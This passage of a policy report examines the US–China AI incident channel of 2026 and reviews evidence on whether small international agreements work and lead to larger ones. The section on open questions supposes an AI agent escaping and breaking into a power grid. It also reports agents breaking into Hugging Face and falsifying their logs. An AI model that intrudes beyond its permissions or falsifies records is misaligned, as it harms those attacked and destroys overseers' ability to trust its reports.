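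The United States followed that approach in September. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

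Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
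| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a term for systems far more capable than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not use it. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble if a later text set different rules for ordinary AI and for systems far more capable than people.

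In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted the dialogue to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Days later the alert system was still not working. To Thema Online's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ - Σι στη σκιά της Nvidia* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the two sides were relying mostly on direct contact between senior officials. These people did not explain the delay.

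Xi and Trump met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the leaders' agreement on military decisions, which Bessent announced the next day, did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then referred only to major military operations. A drone's choice of target would fall under the first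 version but perhaps not the second.

The next round of the dialogue was due by the end of November. Writing on 24 November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, Abiri (2026) described it as still to come and suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date of the round as 27 November. It is unclear whether the round took place.

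Keeping chips out of the dialogue seems to have protected it. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. China objected, but the leaders still met and promised to cooperate on AI. The dialogue remains tied to trade, however, because officials run it through the same mechanism as their trade talks. The trade truce faces a deadline in January 2027, and if it breaks down, the AI talks could too.

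The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi he expected no problems while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor could abandon the channel without breaking any law.

### What the two governments have not settled

An incident channel could be useful even if it never led to anything else. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. An AI incident may begin inside a private company before its government knows about it. That would make the channel different from the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which journalists often compare it with, because the hotline connected two governments that controlled their own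 missiles.

Several basic questions were still open when the leaders met in Shenzhen:

- What counts as an incident, and how serious must it be before one side warns the other?
- How soon must the warning come, and what information must it contain?
- How will each government find out about incidents at its own companies?
- Who will staff the channel?
- What must a government do after it receives a warning?
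- What happens if a government keeps an incident secret?

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raises some of the same questions. It cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that specific issues were left for November because there was not enough time in September. It also calls for consequences for a side that fails to report, which would go considerably further than a voluntary channel.

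The channel's coverage would depend on how the two countries define a reportable event. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Chan, also speaking to VOA, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, an American AI platform, fits Triolo's description but might not fit Chan's. Triolo's trigger would leave out the breach of an Australian government health portal, because it happened in neither country. A two-party channel would not require either country to warn Australia.

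A broad definition of a reportable incident would produce more warnings and give each side more practice using the channel, but it would also reveal more about how companies test their models and where their security fails. A narrow definition would protect those secrets but might leave the channel unused for years, and officials who have never used it could struggle in an emergency. As a compromise, the sides could exchange routine reports on minor incidents and reserve urgent alerts for cases where one side might suspect an attack.

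The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe a warning. A state that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could claim that an AI agent had acted on its own. Technical records might support an honest claim, but they could expose a company's methods, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some of their logs. Triolo suggested assigning technical staff to the channel, perhaps from the existing AI safety institutes. Technical staff could examine such evidence better than diplomats, though each side would need to decide in advance what it was willing to show.

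Both governments also need companies to tell them about serious incidents quickly. The shutdown bill in Congress would give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for a warning meant to stop a crisis. For now, Washington would have to rely largely on state laws and on what companies chose to disclose.

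## Whether small agreements work and lead to larger ones

Supporters of a limited agreement, such as the US–China incident channel, usually claim that it will change what governments do and that it will make a larger agreement more likely. Either claim can be true without the other. A rule about equipment on oil tankers might keep a lot of oil out of the sea without leading to any further agreement. A hotline might make later talks easier even if it changes neither side's policy.

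### The dispute over why states comply

The first claim, that small agreements work, seems easy to defend if states usually keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993) treat this as a working assumption in *On Compliance* because nobody could prove it by counting cases. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the borders it respected against the two it crossed.

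They give practical reasons for this assumption. Governments have limited time for decisions, so officials follow an existing rule unless something important has changed, and anyone who proposes breaking it has to persuade the rest. States also agree only to treaties they can accept, and they settle many objections beforehand. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, nine other parts of the US government had to clear the State Department's draft position. Officials may even change their minds about their country's interests during this process.

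When states fail to comply with an agreement, Chayes and Chayes usually blame vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed circumstances. They therefore recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and often don't work.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that a high rate of compliance may mean only that most treaties are shallow. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals has harmed the music. She counts mistakes at concerts in her own district, which cut rehearsals by 75%, and in one that did not. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.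 Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to break.

They use a model of trade to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish a violation by suspending their agreement for a time. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to prevent cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement, so the suspension has to be longer. Even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

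The history of trade rules fits this prediction. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When the Uruguay Round reduced trade barriers further, members also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. In arms control, where enforcement was weak, the early agreements required little. The SALT II treaty of 1979 cut missile launchers and bombers but would have let each side increase its total number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

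The 1987 missile treaty is a less clear case. Downs and colleagues accept that it was deep, although it had no provisions for enforcement. They discount it, along with later cuts, because the Soviet political system they would use for comparison had disappeared. That reason is less convincing for a treaty the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved, although its leaders' aims had certainly changed by 1987.

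Both sides of the dispute can also cite oil tankers. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were between three and thirty times the limit. In 1978 they required separate tanks for ballast water, so that crews would not have to fill dirty oil tanks with seawater and pump it out again. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but owners complied almost perfectly. Ports could detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and each day of delay cost its owner some $20,000. Inspectors can also see a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. The 1978 rule made violations both easier to detect and more expensive, so the case can't show which change mattered more.

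### What a compliance rate leaves out

To find a treaty's effect, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For example, a country's pollution might have fallen from 100 to 92 anyway.

| | Undemanding treaty | Demanding treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution without a treaty | 92 | 92 |
| Limit in the treaty | 95 | 50 |
| Pollution with the treaty | 92 | 60 |
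| Did the country comply? | Yes | No |
| Reduction due to the treaty | 0 | 32 |

The country complies only with the treaty that achieved nothing, although the other one worked. Researchers can't observe the 92, the level without a treaty, so they have to estimate it. Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions when states signed or the trend before then. Using the starting level of 100 would wrongly credit the undemanding treaty with a reduction of 8.

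Even a treaty that changes behaviour may fail to solve the problem. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the International Whaling Convention kept to their catch quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

### The 2022 review of treaty effects

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, PNAS, 2022) is the broadest attempt to measure what treaties achieve.

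*International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, by Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016), sets out in advance the method for a review of all studies, published or not, that measured the effect of international law on health or on conditions that influence it. The researchers defined these conditions broadly enough to include war, trade, pollution and human rights. Two people would independently screen each title and abstract, and pairs of reviewers would then read the full texts and assess the risk of bias.

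In an account for the organisation Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 suitable studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, according to an interview with team member Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The analysis covered 53 treaties.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. A few may have done harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, for example, but linked GATT to less.

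Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that of the design features they tested, only enforcement seemed to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Enforcement here means provisions such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. These findings favour Downs and colleagues over Chayes and Chayes, but trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement provisions, which neither side would have predicted. One possible reason is that exporters who benefit from a trade agreement press their governments to keep it.

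Negotiations among fewer countries also seemed to produce more effective treaties, particularly when fewer than about five took part. Poirier suggests governments in small groups may be more like-minded or more accountable to each other. Poirier and Hoffman add that large groups may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Both explanations support starting with fewer parties, but if the second is right, adding members later could weaken the rules.

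The evidence has several limits:

- The studies measured very different things, so the researchers converted their results into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its uncertainty. A 1% fall in pollution with an uncertainty of 0.25 points has a Z of 4. A 10% fall with an uncertainty of 5 points has a Z of only 2, although the effect is ten times as large. A pooled result therefore shows better whether treaties had an effect than how much they achieved.
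- Finding no effect on average does not prove that there was none. Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may simply lack good studies.
- Nobody assigned countries to treaties at random, or enforcement provisions to texts. Governments may include sanctions mainly in treaties that they already take seriously, and the sanctions would then get credit for the governments' commitment.
- Records of human rights have become stricter over time, so a country can improve and still appear to stand still. Simmons (2009) reached a more positive conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, which combines statistics with case studies. She found that ratifying these treaties improved practices on average, and she looked mainly to people within each country who had a stake in the rights.
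- The review left out agreements between only two countries, so it provides no direct evidence about hotlines or incident channels.

There is less evidence on soft law. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel* examined the effects of a voluntary code in four rich countries. Most interviewees reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, either 11 months or four years after its adoption. But this is only one code, and interviewees may miss gradual changes.

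### How one agreement could lead to another

The argument that small agreements lead to larger ones relies on five mechanisms. States that see each other keep one promise may trust the next. Officials get used to communicating through a channel and can use it for other business. Negotiators settle definitions that later texts can reuse. Inspectors and scientists get better at monitoring, which makes it possible to check compliance with stricter limits. And an agreement can create domestic supporters, such as agencies, companies and campaigners with a reason to defend it or ask for more.

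The usual example is the sequence of nuclear agreements that began in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach Washington in full. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. On 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground.

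The hotline cannot have led to the test ban. President Kennedy had announced the test ban talks ten days before the hotline agreement, and the line opened on 30 August, after the treaty was signed. The hotline did prove useful in 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship during the Six-Day War, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were going to help the ship, not joining the war.

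The test ban also had a real but limited effect. In 1962 the two superpowers carried out more than 170 tests, most of them in the atmosphere. Under the treaty they stopped testing there, and fallout declined. But each went on to carry out more tests underground than it had carried out in total before the treaty. France and China refused to sign, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

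### How much came from the missile crisis

The missile crisis gave both governments a reason to set up the hotline and probably to sign the test ban. If the crisis also made them more willing to sign later agreements, those agreements would have followed even if the hotline and test ban had no influence on them.

Before the crisis, the United States had offered three times to ban tests in the atmosphere, in 1959, 1961 and August 1962, and the Soviet Union had refused each time. Talks on a complete ban were stuck on how many inspections each side would accept. A partial ban needed none, because other countries could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance. This made it easy to adopt once Khrushchev changed his mind. The crisis was one reason he did, but he was also quarrelling with China, and his scientists had just completed a large series of tests. The superpowers had already agreed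 in 1959, without a comparable crisis, to ban military activity in Antarctica.

It is possible to trace some of the five mechanisms in the later agreements, though each has a rival explanation.

| Mechanism | Possible trace | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Both sides kept the test ban despite disputes over radioactive leaks from underground tests | Neither still needed tests in the atmosphere |
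| Working channel | A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents relied on the hotline for urgent messages | They could have set up a line in 1971 |
| Shared definitions | SALT II defined a "heavy" missile, which the 1972 talks had failed to do | Negotiators had seven more years |
| Monitoring skill | Joint measurements of explosions in 1988 helped complete the checks for a 1974 limit on the size of underground tests | Relations had improved under Mikhail Gorbachev |
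| Domestic supporters | Long-standing supporters of a complete ban helped persuade Congress to suspend American tests in 1992 | The Cold War had ended |

The evidence is strongest for monitoring skill. An international group of seismologists spent two decades testing methods for a worldwide monitoring network, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted much of their design. The evidence is weakest for trust. The Soviet Union had about 100 intercontinental missiles in 1963. By 1972, when it and the United States first limited their missile launchers, it had about 1,500 and had caught up, and both sides had satellites that could count launchers. These changes explain the 1972 limits at least as well as nine years of growing confidence do.

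Small agreements can last for decades and lead to more small agreements without leading to a large one, as those between India and Pakistan have. The Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline since 1971. In 1988 the two governments agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January since 1992. They later agreed to warn each other of ballistic missile tests and to report nuclear accidents. These measures have survived several military crises, but the two countries have never agreed to limit their nuclear weapons.

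Downs and colleagues suspect that new technology, changes in relative prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Governments have little control over most of these four factors. A small agreement may still matter if it lets governments act quickly when conditions improve, as the seismologists' work did.

### How a small agreement can block a larger one

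Weak early rules can become fixed, as Rabitz argues happened in nuclear safety. This is not inevitable, since countries later tightened the Montreal Protocol. Governments also built on the WHO's general treaty on tobacco, though on a smaller scale. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, those that had joined the treaty adopted a separate protocol on illegal trade in 2012, which entered into force in 2018. These cases show that both outcomes are possible, but not how often each occurs.

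Expecting a stricter agreement can also do harm. In Harstad's climate model, countries that expect to renegotiate soon put off investing in clean energy, and if they delay enough, they can end up worse off than with no agreement. This result is theoretical, and Harstad points out that two global climate agreements are too few to test it properly.

A symbolic agreement may relieve the pressure for a real one. Fear of fallout had driven many of the protests against nuclear testing, and the protests faded after the 1963 treaty moved tests underground. The war in Vietnam also drew activists away, so the treaty may not have been the main reason. The treaty did clearer harm inside the US government, where Kennedy promised military leaders a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support. This kept the weapons laboratories busy, and in 1978 the heads of the two main laboratories helped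 to turn President Carter against a complete ban.

Experiments offer more direct evidence that a mild measure can reduce support for a stronger one, though they did not test treaties. In *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that Americans were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose to enrol households automatically in green energy plans. The effect disappeared when respondents learned how little the plans would achieve and that the tax would cost less than they might think. Diplomats may not think like survey respondents, but governments could reduce the risk by being honest about how little a first agreement does.

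Counting signatures as success has a similar effect. *A Critical Evaluation of International Agreements Towards a Revised Categorization for Transfrontier Conservation Areas* examines agreements on nature reserves that cross borders, which generally lack enforcement and adequate provision for resources. A reserve still counts as established once governments have signed a formal agreement, so a government can claim success before anybody has protected any land.

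Parallel bodies can also weaken rules by letting states and companies choose the most lenient one. There is good evidence of this in fishing, where owners have registered boats in countries outside an agreement to escape its quotas. But powerful states can also use parallel bodies to obtain stricter rules. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries, dissatisfied with the UN agency for intellectual property, took the subject to the trade talks, which produced a stricter agreement on patents and copyright, backed by trade sanctions. For AI standards, critics have shown that companies can choose among bodies, but not yet that companies use this choice to weaken the rules.

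The possible loss from blocking a larger agreement depends on how likely that agreement was to begin with. In the earlier example, a small agreement brings a benefit of 3 and a comprehensive one has a 2% chance of bringing 100, so the small agreement is worth signing even if it removes that chance completely. If the chance were 20%, the small agreement would do more harm than good by lowering it below 17%. People who think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely therefore have little reason to fear blocking it, unless they think a comprehensive agreement would bring enormous benefits.

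### Five tests for a useful small agreement

The evidence is too thin for a reliable formula, but it suggests five things to look for in a proposal.

1. A named action. The tanker rule worked once governments told owners what to install. If nobody can say what a party must do differently, the agreement probably changes nothing.
2. A responsible body. Somebody has to carry out the action, and somebody should check it. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* lists a secretariat, a budget and a decision-making body among the features that specialists on environmental treaties consider essential. The 2022 review is a warning that oversight may achieve little unless consequences follow.
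3. Observable results. The parties should measure both compliance and the problem itself, since whaling quotas that everyone kept did not save the whales.
4. A date for revision. A fixed date makes it harder to leave a weak rule in place by default. To avoid the problem in Harstad's model, the parties could promise not to demand more from those who acted early.
5. A route to wider membership or stricter terms. The text should say who can join and how members can strengthen it, because a new treaty would need everybody's approval again.

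Past agreements that proved useful did not pass every test.

| Test | Hotline, 1963 | Test ban, 1963 | Tanker equipment rule, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named action | Keep a direct line open | Do not test except underground | Install separate ballast tanks |
| Responsible body | Staff at each end | No treaty body; governments watched each other | National inspectors and port authorities |
| Observable results | Regular test messages | Radioactivity in the air | Tanks on the ship, oil in the sea |
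| Date for revision | None | None | None, but members meet regularly |
| Route to growth | New agreements between the two powers | Open to all states, but the three original members can veto changes | Amendments take effect unless enough members object |

The rules for amending an agreement affected whether members could make it stricter. In 1991, members of the test ban treaty held a conference to turn it into a complete ban. The attempt failed because the United States opposed the change and, as an original member, could veto any amendment. A year later, members of the tanker agreement amended it to require double hulls on new tankers. The Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska in 1989 also helped them, as did the response of the United States, a large market, which passed its own law requiring double hulls on tankers that used its ports.
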